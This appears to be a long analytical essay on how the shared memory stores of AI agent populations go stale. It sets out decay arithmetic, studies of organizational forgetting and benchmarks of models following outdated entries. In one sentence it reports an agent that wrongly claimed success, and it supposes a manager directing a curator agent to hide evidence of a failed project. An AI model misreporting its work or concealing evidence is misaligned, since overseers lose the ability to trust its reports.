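A population could also bypass the store by training its experience into the model's weights. Jack Morris (2025) argues for this in *Stuffing Context is not Memory, Updating Weights is*, saying that a model can read documents without learning to use them, though he still sees a place for retrieval. Training would avoid some limits of written notes, and every copy of the updated model would have the lesson without searching for it. But weights go out of date too. In 2026 the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode still gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024. Weights also don't record where a lesson came from. If the training data includes old sessions in which `cust_price` was the right field, someone still has to find out that it no longer is.

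### From tidy entries to true ones

Karpathy's claim about the effort of maintaining a knowledge base assumes that the tedious part is the bookkeeping. This is plausible for reading notes, where the wiki only has to agree with its sources. But agents act on their entries, so the entries have to agree with the world. Even if updating cross-references becomes almost effortless, finding out whether a claim still holds can take a lot of work.

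Suppose the wholesaler had all the tools in the table before its engineers moved the agreed prices. The provenance of the note about `cust_price` would lead to a session in which the field gave the right total, and the version history would show no suspicious edits. The note wouldn't expire, because agents use it every day. A check that the field exists would succeed, because the engineers left the field in place. No replacement link would exist until an agent happened to come across `contract_price`.

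A scheduled review might even make matters worse. Anthropic's documentation describes dreams as replacing stale or contradicted entries with "the latest value", but a dream reads only the store and past transcripts, so it can only use the latest value an agent has seen. Here the transcripts show hundreds of agents following the note and getting a price without an error, which a curator could reasonably take as confirmation. A pointer would have helped, but nobody had documented which field held the prices, which was why the agents needed a note.

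Anthropic's successful curators all had something reliable to check against. The database test supplied the correct answer after every question, the legal briefs had a list of required facts, and the mountain stayed in place and the session records showed the way across it. These results are good evidence that current models can keep a store consistent with the information they have, but much weaker evidence that curators will discover when that information is out of date.

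Supporters can reasonably reply that checking is also labour, so it can be copied too. A curator with access to the database could compare a few recent invoices with both price fields every morning, and copies of it could check thousands of other entries. Each check would serve the whole population, so the amount of checking per agent would fall as the population grew. For facts that an agent can look up or test in seconds, copying labour may well solve most of the problem.

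Other entries can be tested only by waiting for events that curators can't speed up. Suppose the shared memory contains the lesson that customers pay sooner if they get a reminder after ten days. To test whether this is still true, a curator has to send reminders and wait for the payments. A thousand curators could test many such lessons at once, but each test would still take weeks, and customers' habits might change in the meantime.

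## When decay sets a ceiling and when it is only a running cost

A population with thousands of curators can still fall behind if entries go bad faster than the curators can check them. A simple calculation shows when this would happen. It uses made-up round numbers and counts all entries as equally useful, so it illustrates how decay, growth and checking interact but does not predict the size of any real store.

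### Where the stock levels off

Suppose the wholesaler's agents add g new true entries to their store each day, while a share d of the true entries turns false. The stock of true entries, K, grows until the daily losses, dK, are as large as the daily additions. It levels off at

K = g/d

If agents add 1,000 entries a day and 1% of the stock turns false each day, the stock of true entries levels off at 100,000. Starting from empty, it reaches half that level in 69 days and 97% in a year. After that, new entries mostly replace those that have turned false.

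If curators repair 90% of the entries that turn false, the store loses 0.1% of its entries a day and levels off at 1,000,000 entries. But at that size 10,000 entries turn false every day, so the curators must make 9,000 repairs a day, nine for every new entry.

The higher level therefore comes mostly from extra labour. If a repair takes as much work as a discovery, and the population can do only 1,000 repairs and discoveries in total each day, it can sustain at most 100,000 true entries however it divides the work. If a repair takes a tenth of the work, the same labour can sustain up to a million. Repairs probably take less work in many cases, because a curator repairing a stale entry already knows what question to ask.

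### Growing populations

The stock doesn't level off if the number of new entries keeps growing, for instance because the wholesaler keeps adding agents. If g grows at rate r, the true stock tends towards g/(r + d), which also grows at rate r. Decay lowers the stock but not its growth rate.

For example, if g grows by 0.2% a day, the stock without decay would be 500 times the day's new entries. With 1% decay a day, it would be about 83 times, or a sixth as large. Both stocks would double about once a year, and the one with decay would reach any given size about two and a half years later.

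This result assumes that growth comes from outside the store. Decay does more damage if agents need old entries to find new ones. Suppose every 1,000 true entries lead to 12 new ones a day. Without decay, the stock would grow by 1.2% a day and double in 58 days. With 1% daily decay, it would grow by 0.2% a day and take 347 days to double. If decay rose above 1.2%, the stock would shrink. General lessons and skills may grow this way, since agents use old ones to build new ones. The model fits separate facts poorly, because knowing which field holds a price doesn't help much in finding the next fact.

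### Changes that nobody announces

So far the curators have known which entries to repair. If changes come unannounced, the curators must search for the false entries, and many of their checks will only confirm that an entry is still true.

Search engines have the same problem, because their copies of web pages go out of date when the pages change. Cho and Garcia-Molina (2000), in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, worked out how many copies stay current if pages change at random times. Applied to a memory store, their result assumes that curators make L checks a day, going through all K entries in a fixed order, and that each check restores the entry if it has become false. Each entry then gets a check every K/L days. An entry is still true t days after a check with probability e^(−dt). Averaging this over the time between checks and multiplying by K gives the number of true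 entries:

(L/d)(1 − e^(−dK/L))

With 1,000 checks a day and 1% decay, stores of different sizes compare as follows.

| Entries in the store | Days between checks | True entries | Share stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50 | 39,000 | 21% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 63,000 | 37% |
| 200,000 | 200 | 86,000 | 57% |
| 500,000 | 500 | 99,000 | 80% |

The number of true entries never exceeds L/d, here 100,000, however large the store becomes. If somebody announced every change, 1,000 repairs a day would keep all the entries in a 100,000-entry store true. Without announcements, 1,000 checks a day keep 63,000 of them true, and keeping 95,000 true takes about 9,700 checks a day.

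L/d is a ceiling only for a fixed number of checks. If the population doubles both its checks and its store, it has twice as many true entries. The ceiling therefore limits a population only if checking cannot grow with it.

Software can detect some changes automatically. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked the official registry of the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets agents find and call outside tools, as it grew from 3,510 to 18,966 active entries in 89 days. A program can compute a hash of each description, a short code that changes when the text changes, and send a curator only the entries whose hash is different. In the last 30 days of that period, this would have flagged about 39 descriptions a day, or two per 1,000 entries. At that rate, a store of 100,000 entries would need about 200 repairs a day.

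However, a hash detects only changes to text. A tool's behavior can change while its description stays the same, much as the wholesaler's `cust_price` field kept its name when it stopped holding current prices.

### When a store is worse than none

A stale entry can also do harm, because an agent may follow it. Suppose an agent gains b from using a true entry and loses h from following a stale one. If a share s of the entries it uses is stale, its average gain per use is (1 − s)b − sh. The store is worse than none once

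s > b/(b + h)

If a stale entry hurts as much as a true one helps, this happens when half the entries are stale. If it hurts twice as much (h = 2b), this happens when a third are stale.

In that second case, the store of 100,000 in the table does more harm than good, although it has 24,000 more true entries than the store of 50,000. The best store size is (L/d) ln(1 + b/h), or about 41,000 entries, of which 33,000 are true. Accounting for harm therefore cuts the useful ceiling to a third of L/d, but this lower ceiling still doubles when the number of checks doubles.

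A store that agents only add to has no such protection. At 1,000 new entries a day and 1% daily decay, its stale share passes one third after about 87 days. *Agent Memory: Characterization and System Implications of Stateful Long-Horizon Workloads* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) compared ten memory systems and found that none pruned entries by default, although some replaced entries that conflicted with new ones. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a test in which an agent with append-only memory scored lower (0.21) than one without memory (0.31) after facts changed.

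For the wholesaler, h could be far larger than 2b. A correct note about prices saves an agent a minute of searching, while a stale one can lead to hundreds of wrong invoices. If h is 100 times b, about 99% of the store's entries have to be true for it to be worth using, and curators would have to check every entry about every two days. It would make more sense for agents to check such a note just before they rely on it, and to skip notes that would do no harm if stale.

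### Choosing what to check

Curators can get more out of the same number of checks by choosing them well. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, propose a rule for this. If an agent thinks an entry is stale with probability q, finding out is worth

min{qh, (1 − q)b}

An agent that still uses the entry benefits from learning that it is false, and an agent that has stopped using it benefits from learning that it is true. Checking has no value when the agent is already certain and is most valuable when q = b/(b + h), the break-even point for using the entry. The rule also accounts for how often the entry comes up and how long the answer is likely to hold. The agent checks only if the result is worth more than continuing its task.

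Wu and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated world where paths closed and prices changed without notice. Their agent started with 26 entries, all true. Without any checks, it succeeded on 86% of the steps where an entry still held and 6% of those where it had become false, or 51% overall. With up to 12 checking actions per 100 steps, it succeeded on 62% of steps if it eagerly checked every doubt and 72% if it followed the rule. With no limit, checks took up 11% of all steps under the rule and 71% under eager checking, which still did worse.

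This is the closest thing to a measurement of how much ongoing work checking takes, though a world with 26 entries is tiny. Many of the checks also took no extra work, because using an entry showed the agent whether it still worked. The wholesaler's agents could not check `cust_price` this way, because it still returns a plausible number.

Agents can easily check the wrong entries. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested language models that inherited six memories and could look up the sources of two. One memory warned against an action, but a newer record had withdrawn the warning. The models followed the outdated warning in about three quarters of cases, almost always because they had used their checks on other memories. In a similar test, a one-sentence instruction to check memories that ruled out a possible action removed most of these errors. The formula with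 L would treat models with and without the instruction as having the same supply of checks, so it can understate what better curation achieves.

Some entries are not worth checking. Cho and Garcia-Molina give the example of five pages that change one, two, three, four and five times a day, with five checks a day to divide among them. The plan that keeps the most copies current on average never checks the page that changes five times a day, because its copy would go stale again almost at once and the check does more good on another page. In a memory store, facts that change this quickly are good candidates for pointers.

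### Fast and slow knowledge

A single decay rate can be misleading. In Bharti's registry, a median of 1.5% of entries changed in some way each day. Only 12% of entries changed within 30 days, compared with the 36% that would have changed if every change had hit a different entry, because the same entries kept changing. The most active 5% produced 61% of all changes, and three quarters of the entries that Bharti could follow for long enough never changed.

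Suppose 900 of the wholesaler's 1,000 new entries a day cover topics like stock levels and staff rotas, and go out of date at 5% a day. The other 100 cover topics like how to read a customs form, and go out of date at 0.01% a day. The first group levels off at 18,000 entries and the second at 1,000,000. Using the average decay rate of the new entries, 4.5%, would give a total of only about 22,000.

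The slow stock takes 19 years to get halfway to its limit, but it overtakes the fast one after six months. When both stocks are full, the fast entries make up 2% of the store but 90% of the daily losses. A population that looked up such facts instead of storing them would avoid most of its upkeep and keep nearly all its long-term knowledge.

This supports the engineering view, but agents may need facts that change quickly far more often than facts that change slowly. A million true entries about customs forms won't help an agent that needs to know whether an item is in stock this morning.

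### Looking for contradictions

Comparing every entry with every other would create a different kind of ceiling, because the work grows with the square of the number of entries. A store of N entries has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is about 5 billion for 100,000 entries. Ten times as many curators could then handle a store only about three times as large.

Curators can avoid this by comparing only related entries. *MemForest* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that looks for duplicates by comparing each new fact with at most four similar ones. Searching for contradictions the same way would take at most 400,000 comparisons for the whole store. Checking 1,000 new entries a day would take at most 4,000 comparisons daily, however large the store became.

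A system that saves work this way will miss some contradictions. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built a system that searches Wikipedia for passages related to a claim and judges whether any of them contradicts it. They used it, with people confirming the results, to estimate that at least 3.3% of facts in the English Wikipedia contradict another fact, which would be tens of millions of facts. On a set of such cases, the best fully automatic system ranked an inconsistent fact above a consistent one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models can probably do better, but contradictions between entries that don't look related will remain hard to find.

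### What upkeep costs today

Published costs for organizing entries are low. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) reports that the average cost of adding an item to a knowledge base fell from $0.015 to about $0.008 as the base grew to 500,000 items. At the lower price, the wholesaler's 1,000 new entries a day would cost about $8. Tidying can cost even less. In *SkillOps*, Song, Pu and Zhao (2026) used fixed rules to merge, repair and retire skills in a library, with almost no model calls. But they filled out their larger libraries with artificially damaged skills, whose defects may have been easier for rules to catch.

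Upkeep can still make up a large share of the total cost. *MEME* (2026) tested a wiki built on Karpathy's design with a small, inexpensive model. The wiki cost $1.39 per test episode, about 84% of which went into writing it rather than answering questions from it. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) found that two memory systems used 13 and 21 times as many tokens as the history they were processing. Upkeep costs depend heavily on the method, though. In *Use and Disuse* (2026), one way of consolidating memories took 34% of an agent's running cost and another took about 1%.

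Putting more resources into upkeep doesn't always produce a better memory. Omri and colleagues measured the energy that different systems needed to process a long history and answer 300 questions about it. Letta, in which a language model manages its own memory, used 27 times as much energy as a plain keyword search and got 28% of the answers right, against 47% for the search. Scores depended on finding exact details, which suits keyword search, but the result still shows that a company could spend a lot on curation with little benefit.

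Whether decay sets a ceiling depends more on whether the computation per entry rises as the store grows. It rose in three of the systems that Omri and colleagues tested, including Letta. Each new piece of history made the model search and reassess a larger store, so total token use grew faster than the history. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) attributes such differences to how much of the store each update changes. Two systems that update only a small part of the store took 4 and 16 seconds per question, including the time to build the memory. Two that reorganize much more of it took 117 and 155 seconds but gave better answers.

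Extra curators may not help either if each step must wait for the previous one. Chen and colleagues found that two leading systems spent 91% and 94% of their model-call time on upkeep while building a memory. Even unlimited parallel capacity would have made the build at most 1.6 times faster, because each rewrite started from the result of the last. This is a serious problem for the argument that a company can simply copy its curators, but MemForest largely removes it by arranging summaries in a tree. A new fact changes only the summaries above it, so curators can work on different branches at once. MemForest built memories 4.7 to 8.8 times faster than one of the leading systems.

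Almost all these figures cover organizing text and leave out L, the work of finding out whether an entry is still true. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) even omits maintenance from its cost table because systems often do it in the background. Apart from the 11% in Wu and colleagues' small simulation, there is little evidence of what resources a real population would need for checking.

### What each side has to assume

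People who expect a ceiling have to argue that checking can't grow with the population. It might not if the checks need something that agents can't copy, such as access to a laboratory or the attention of the wholesaler's engineers. It also might not if the work per entry rises with the size of the store, but today's evidence for this comes from particular designs, and other designs avoid it. People who expect a ceiling also have to explain why slowly decaying knowledge would not keep accumulating for many years, or why the accumulated knowledge would be of little use.

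People who expect engineers to solve the problem have to reject the assumption that repairs stay laborious. Even without a ceiling, the running cost can be very high. Suppose somebody announces every change, curators repair every stale entry, and the stock grows at a rate r. If a repair takes c times as much work as a discovery, upkeep takes this share of the labour that goes into the store:

cd/(cd + r)

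If a shared memory grows by 0.2% a day and 1% of it goes stale each day, upkeep takes 83% of the labour when a repair takes as much work as a discovery, and 33% when it takes a tenth as much. If only 0.01% goes stale each day, with the same growth, upkeep takes 5% even when a repair takes as much work as a discovery. When changes are unannounced, finding the stale entries adds to the upkeep in each case.

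## What forgetting in human organizations shows about AI populations

The burden of upkeep depends on how fast knowledge goes bad. AI populations are too new to have a long record of this, but economists have tried to measure it in shipyards, pizza stores and an aircraft factory. One of their estimates implies that a shipyard that stopped building would lose almost everything it had learned within a year, while another implies that it would lose nothing.

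For AI, the causes matter more than the rates, because agents would escape some of them and not others.

### A learning curve that forgets

In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an aircraft falls as a factory builds more of them. Economists write this as

L = A · E^(−b)

where L is the labour that the next unit takes, A is a constant, E is experience, and b measures how fast the factory learns. With b = 0.32, doubling experience cuts labour by 20%. In the traditional version, E is the number of units built so far, so a plane from ten years ago counts as much as one from last month.

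Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple changed this in a 1990 study of the US shipyards that built cargo ships during the Second World War. In their version, experience shrinks every month before the latest output adds to it:

E(this month) = δ · E(last month) + output(last month)

Here δ is the monthly *retention rate*. A retention rate is the share of a stock of knowledge still usable after a stated period without upkeep. Researchers choose the values of b and δ that best fit a factory's labour records. They don't observe knowledge directly, so anything else that raises labour hours after a slow period can look like forgetting.

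The method also works only when a factory's output varies. Benkard (2000) notes in *Learning and Forgetting* that records from a steady production line might be explained equally well by a 20% learning rate with no forgetting or a 25% rate with some forgetting.

Lockheed's L-1011, a passenger jet, suited the method because its sales were erratic. The company built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, with yearly output ranging from 4 to 42. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth of what the first took. Then the hours rose again, which a traditional learning curve cannot explain. Adding δ explained more than three quarters of the variation that the traditional curve left unexplained. Because a productive factory may also sell more planes, Benkard used outside influences on demand and production costs, such as the oil price and world economic output, to separate cause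 from effect. He estimated that Lockheed kept 96% of its experience from one month to the next, or 61% over a year.

*The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (Darr, Argote and Epple, 1995) tracked 36 pizza stores in Pennsylvania weekly for a year and a half. Ten franchisees of the same corporation owned the stores. The cost of a pizza fell as stores gained experience, but that experience faded quickly, faster than Benkard later found at Lockheed.

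Argote and colleagues had also found fast forgetting in the shipyards in their 1990 study. kingcnut's *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* quotes César Hidalgo, who studies how economies accumulate knowledge, as putting the loss at 15 to 25% a month.

| Study | Setting | Kept after a month | Kept after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple | Wartime shipyards | 75–85% | 3–14% |
| Darr and colleagues | Pizza stores | Less than at Lockheed | Less than at Lockheed |
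| Benkard | Lockheed L-1011 | 96% | 61% |

### The estimates come down

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records from the US National Archives to account for changes in what the yards were building, since a yard that switches to an unfamiliar product needs more labour even if it has forgotten nothing. He found much less forgetting than the earlier work had, and concluded that the true rate "may well be zero".

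Hidalgo gives Thompson's estimate of knowledge loss as 3 to 6% a month, which would leave a yard with 48 to 69% of its knowledge after a year. The two accounts are compatible if Thompson's estimates were too imprecise to rule out zero loss. On either account, the shipyards are no longer evidence that organizations forget most of what they know within a year.

The Lockheed result also faces a serious challenge from Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), who argue in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting* that simpler explanations work at least as well. Two of them had analyzed production costs at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s. According to Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, their model included strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft, since an airline with a grounded plane may demand parts from an unfinished one. The model closely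 matched the costs of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 jet without any organizational forgetting. For Lockheed's L-1011, they had to use a stand-in for parts shortages and still found some forgetting, but much less than Benkard had.

They also found that costs at both companies rose slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. The slight rise is only weak evidence against Benkard's estimate, because at his rates a complete stop of three months would destroy about 12% of a factory's experience and raise the labour per plane by about 8%. The quick recovery is harder to reconcile with his estimate, by which a factory that went back to its old pace would need 17 months to close half the gap.

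Some forgetting probably did occur at Lockheed, but 4% a month now looks more like a high estimate than a typical one.

### Practised hands and written notes

These studies mostly measured a kind of knowledge that a shared memory store does not hold. Benkard distinguished industries such as chemicals, where engineers learn by adjusting the process, from industries such as aircraft and shipbuilding, where workers get faster by repeating their tasks. When he wrote, researchers had documented forgetting only in aircraft, ships and service franchises. All three need a lot of labour, rely on what individual workers learn, and have fairly high turnover. He doubted that forgetting mattered in every industry where firms learn.

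A worker who hasn't assembled a particular door for a year will be slower at it. A written procedure doesn't fade, though it may become wrong if the door changes. Lockheed rarely changed its production process once it was under way, and Benkard estimated the effect of introducing a new model separately. His estimate of 4% forgetting a month is therefore very little evidence of how fast true statements become false.

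This makes it hard to use these rates to predict how AI memory decays. The economists measured the loss of practice and of experienced people, while the strongest argument for lasting decay in AI populations concerns unannounced change. Examining each cause of forgetting separately is a better way to find out which findings apply to AI.

### Staff turnover and model replacement

An organization keeps much of what it knows in routines, which *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) defines as rules, procedures, conventions and the beliefs that support them. Routines can survive a lot of turnover. New police officers, for example, reliably learn to behave like police officers, even when that behavior has little to do with why they joined. The transfer tends to fail when many newcomers arrive at once or when those who should teach them have too little time.

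Lockheed had an unusual version of this problem because its union contract let senior workers move into better jobs when they opened and displace junior colleagues during layoffs. One vacancy could set off as many as ten moves, so many workers had to learn new jobs even if few left the company. But turnover does not explain every case. Argote and colleagues accounted for hiring and firing in the shipyards and found that neither contributed much to the forgetting.

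Every AI session starts like an employee's first day, so in that respect turnover is total, even though agents do not retire. Once a lesson is in shared memory, though, it is not lost when the session that produced it ends.

The closest equivalent to losing experienced staff is replacing the model. All the agents then change on the same day, which is an extreme case of many newcomers arriving at once. Some notes will no longer fit the new model. For example, a warning to count invoice lines twice may have helped a model that often miscounted, but it wastes time for one that doesn't. The new model may also need to be told about conditions that the old one relied on but never wrote down.

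Still, this looks much milder than human turnover, since agents can use the records of both weaker and stronger agents, as Kim and colleagues found. A company that has the old model's weights can also keep running it and compare its answers with the new model's. The makers of Fogbank would have had a much easier time if they could have brought back their retired experts in the same way. A company that rents its model can't count on this, because the developer may withdraw it.

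### What nobody wrote down

Levitt and March write that organizations leave much of their experience unrecorded because recording it takes too much effort, and that the effort required depends on information technology. AI agents' sessions are logged automatically, so recording their experience takes almost no effort.

*Remembrance of things past?* (de Holan and Phillips, 2004) sorts organizational forgetting into types, using cases from strategic alliances between companies. *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, presents the scheme for managers. Accidental forgetting includes both losing established knowledge and failing to capture new knowledge. Automatic logs largely prevent the failure to capture what agents themselves see and do, but they miss what a wholesaler's sales manager knows about a difficult customer and has never typed anywhere.

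An organization can also record a lesson but forget the reasons for it. Levitt and March observe that routines preserve "the lessons, but not the history", and Easterby-Smith and Lyles note that organizations may forget why they set up particular systems. A firm might require two signatures on every refund long after the fraud that prompted the rule has become impossible, because nobody dares to remove the rule without knowing its purpose.

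Consolidation can do the same to an AI population's lessons. But if the curator keeps the provenance, a later agent can open the raw record and see what happened, whereas a human successor can rarely replay the meeting at which somebody made a rule. For AI agents, this kind of forgetting therefore depends largely on what a company chooses to keep, and it may discard too much to save storage or reading time.

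### Neglected files

If people neglect their records because upkeep is dull, curation agents remove that cause, provided someone pays for them. These agents also have fewer places to maintain than a human organization does. In a 1991 review of organizational memory, James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson found that it is spread across an organization's people, culture, procedures, structure, workplaces and outside archives. A manager can correct the handbook and still find staff following the old rule from habit, or because a printed form has a box for it. Levitt and March describe subgroups that preserve their own versions of the past, and these versions regain influence when the leadership changes.

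An AI population keeps most of its knowledge in the model's weights, its instructions and its store, which makes deliberate forgetting much easier than in a human organization. The management literature treats deliberate forgetting as useful because organizations sometimes have to unlearn an established practice or stop a new bad habit from taking hold. Employees can't forget a procedure on command, but a curator can delete an entry from the store so that no later session sees it. Copies may survive in summaries and general lessons, as AAIF warned, but a program can search for them.

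Ending the neglect may also remove a useful check on whether information is still correct. When a new employee asks a colleague which field holds customer prices, the colleague may reply that the engineers changed it in the spring. Levitt and March saw this problem in the 1980s, when firms began to put their routines into expert systems, programs that applied fixed rules. These systems made retrieval more reliable but did not easily reproduce the "casual validity checking" that happens when people ask one another.

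Today's agents are far more flexible than expert systems and can doubt what they read. But in a human office, the doubt often comes from a third person who happens to know better. An AI population needs a deliberate mechanism for this, such as letting agents attach warnings to entries.

### Blame and careers

People also preserve false lessons because the truth would embarrass them. Levitt and March report that leaders tend to credit successes to their own actions and blame failures on others or on circumstances. Supporters of a failed policy often conclude that the organization didn't pursue it vigorously enough.

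An agent has no career to protect. The session that wrote a mistaken entry has usually ended by the time another agent discovers the mistake, and the second agent has no obvious reason to defend it. This source of forgetting is therefore mostly absent among agents. Their reports can still be inaccurate. In the clash that Lyu and colleagues recorded, an agent wrongly reported success without any wish to save face.

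People outside the agent population can still shape its shared store to protect their careers. A manager whose project failed might tell a curator to leave out the evidence, or choose measures of success that hide the failure. This could be easier with agents that follow instructions well than with employees who have to be persuaded.

Office politics also gives organizations internal critics, which copies of one model lack. Levitt and March argue that organizations often judge their results more soberly than individuals do, because some members opposed the original decision and feel no need to defend it. New leaders are especially critical of their predecessors' record. A company could instruct some agents to act as critics, but critics that share a model with the agents they criticize may miss the same errors.

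### Success with an inferior method

Organizations can get stuck with a poor method because they are good at it, which Levitt and March call a competency trap. Each success with the familiar method leads them to use it more, so they never practice the better method enough to see its advantage. The standard typewriter keyboard is one of Levitt and March's examples.

Agents with a shared memory store can fall into the same trap. Suppose the wholesaler's agents have built up hundreds of notes on an old reporting tool and need five minutes per report with it. A new tool takes eight minutes at first but would take three once the agents had learned from writing 100 reports with it. If they always choose the tool that is faster now, they will never write those 100 reports. Their records will correctly show that the old tool has been faster every time. More accurate notes wouldn't help, because the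 store contains no evidence of how fast the agents could become with the new tool.

The trap therefore also applies to AI populations, but they may escape it faster. Learning the new tool would take at most 300 extra minutes of agent time, and each later report would save two minutes. The population would recover the time spent learning after 250 reports in all. A team that writes five reports a week would need almost a year to reach that point, while a population that writes 1,000 a day would reach it on the first day.

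Having a single owner also helps. Levitt and March point out that experiments often benefit the firms that copy the successes more than the firm that took the risk, which gives every firm a reason to let others go first. In a population with one owner and one store, the owner pays for the experiment and gains from every copy. Somebody still has to decide to run the experiment, though, and if the company rewards its agents only for finishing each report quickly, they may avoid the new tool just as people would.

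Such caution can be rational, as it was at Lockheed. Benkard's industry contacts told him that even improvements could set productivity back because they upset the workers' routines, so firms kept their processes unchanged for as long as possible. Agents have fewer habits to unlearn. They can load different instructions in the next session, and the company can restore the old ones if the change fails.

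### Changed circumstances

These advantages do not stop the world from changing. Levitt and March argue that some difficulties of learning from experience would remain even if people and organizations had no avoidable faults. The past predicts the future imperfectly, and ordinary life rarely produces enough comparable cases to show what caused what. These difficulties are worst when the environment changes quickly.

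Other learners cause part of that change. A discount that won customers last year may fail this year because competitors have copied it. If those competitors also run large AI populations, they may respond within hours, and the wholesaler's lessons about them could become outdated faster than a sales team's lessons ever did. AI could therefore speed up the decay of knowledge as well as its collection, though nobody has measured this effect.

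Even small changes can make experience less useful. The same plants built the original L-1011 and the later L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors. Benkard estimated that experience with one version counted for only about 70% as much when workers built the other. The first L-1011-500 therefore took about 25% more labour than another original L-1011 would have. Workers had to discover which of their skills still applied, and an agent that retrieves a lesson from a slightly different task faces the same difficulty.

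Changed circumstances are thus the cause of forgetting that applies most fully to AI, and the one the factory studies provide the least evidence about.

### Why companies cannot copy themselves

Gwern Branwen has proposed a more general explanation of why companies age. He argues that companies cannot replicate themselves, because they consist of people and the relations between them, which nobody can copy faithfully. A company cannot even reproduce itself from one decade to the next, since new people gradually replace those who made it work, and it slowly loses what was good about it. In his view, this is also why the best firms haven't multiplied like successful organisms until their descendants dominated every industry, even though companies differ greatly in quality and markets reward the better ones.

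If Branwen is right, AI populations should age much less. The wholesaler can copy a successful population's weights, instructions and memory store exactly. It could make ten copies, have each curate its memory store by different rules, compare their results after a month and continue with the best. If all ten deteriorated, it could return to the saved original. An ordinary company can copy another's handbook, but it can't restore its own staff to how they were before a bad reorganization.

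Franchises offer a partial test, since a chain tries to reproduce the same business many times. The pizza stores shared a parent corporation and still lost experience quickly. This fits Branwen's argument, because a franchise copies the recipes and procedures but not the people who are good at using them, whereas AI would copy both.

Software is a harder case for his argument. Anyone can copy a large program perfectly, yet Robin Hanson counts large programs among the systems that rot. An exact copy protects a program from loss but doesn't adapt it to new hardware or users. Similarly, all ten copies of the wholesaler's population would start with the stale note about `cust_price`. Comparing them would help only if at least one copy came across the new field and the company's measure of success counted wrong prices against the others. Branwen's argument therefore supports the optimists' view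 more strongly for lost knowledge than for knowledge that has become false.

### Growth despite forgetting

Levitt and March devote most of their review to how organizational learning goes wrong, but conclude, "Despite the problems, organizations learn." They add that learning should be compared with real alternatives, such as bargaining and choice, which also produce mistakes. Lockheed cut the labour per plane to a sixth while losing 4% of its experience every month, if Benkard is right.

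By the same estimates, Lockheed's experience would level off at the equivalent of about 42 planes if it built 20 a year. The same arithmetic limits a memory store with steady additions. Without forgetting, Lockheed would have had the experience of 250 planes by the end. If the learning curve held that far, the last plane would have taken a third as much labour as it would with forgetting.

Yet that level would not have been a lasting limit. Doubling the rate of production would double the experience at which the factory levelled off and eventually cut the labour per plane by a little over a third. Benkard calculated that building a single version of the plane at 40 a year instead of 20 would have lowered the average labour per plane by 13% over the whole run, even though the factory would still have been learning for much of it.

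Economies fit this pattern too. They have become vastly more productive over the past two centuries even though their firms kept losing people, files and skills. New companies replaced old ones that had stopped adapting, and Lockheed itself abandoned the L-1011 after losing several billion dollars on it. An AI population may likewise occasionally have to discard a whole memory store and start again from its raw records, which would be much less disruptive than a bankruptcy.

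The evidence from human organizations therefore suggests that forgetting is more likely to keep slowing collective learning than to cap it. However, that evidence comes from economies in which the number of workers and the volume of production also grew. If an AI population's owner kept it at a fixed size, its learning could still level off, as a factory's does at constant output.

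## What outdated entries do to the agents that read them

Stale entries would hardly matter if agents always recognized them. An agent that found both price notes in the wholesaler's store would use `contract_price`, ignore `cust_price` and lose only the time it took to read the old note. The company could leave its stale entries in place, because agents would never do worse with the store than without it, whatever share of its entries were stale.

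In 2026 several groups tested how language models respond to outdated facts. Sometimes the models acted on an old fact because the search didn't return the update. Other times the search returned both versions and the model followed the old one. Models could also describe a change correctly when asked about it, yet plan as if it hadn't happened. Using stronger models reduces some of these failures much more than others.

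### When the agent never sees the update

Ordinary search is bad at telling current facts from outdated ones. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) uses 892 facts from Wikidata that had changed in the real world, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for, and stores every version of each fact. A question about Sagan's current team matches all the versions about equally well, because they all name Sagan. A standard similarity search put an outdated version first 53% of the time, so an agent that read only the first result would often miss the update. The current version was among the first five results for 98.5% of questions, but outdated versions nearly always appeared with it.

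Re-sorting the top results by date put the current version first for 93% of questions. But that share fell to 74% when later statements shortened a person's name, for instance from "Marcelo Ebrard" to "Ebrard", which made them harder to match to the question.

Even the most capable agent can't use an update that nobody has added to the store. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested four sizes of the Qwen3 model, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one set of tasks, such as booking a flight on a user's usual airline, the model's only information was a stale note. The models followed the note 92 to 100% of the time. A person would probably have done the same, since nothing in the prompt gave a reason to doubt it. The wholesaler's agents are in this position until one of them comes across `contract_price`.

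### Following the old version with the new one in view

Once the store holds both notes, the agent has to choose between them. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice with a benchmark of numbered statements, in which a later statement replaces an earlier one on the same subject. For example, an early statement is that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one is that Thomas Kyd wrote it. The instructions explain the rule and tell the model to rely only on the statements, so the right answer is Thomas Kyd.

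In the first test, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as the text returned by the search grew from 64 to 512 tokens, although the newest statement was always included. This doesn't show that outdated statements caused the errors, because longer texts contain more distractions of every kind, and the questions with an outdated version may have been harder anyway.

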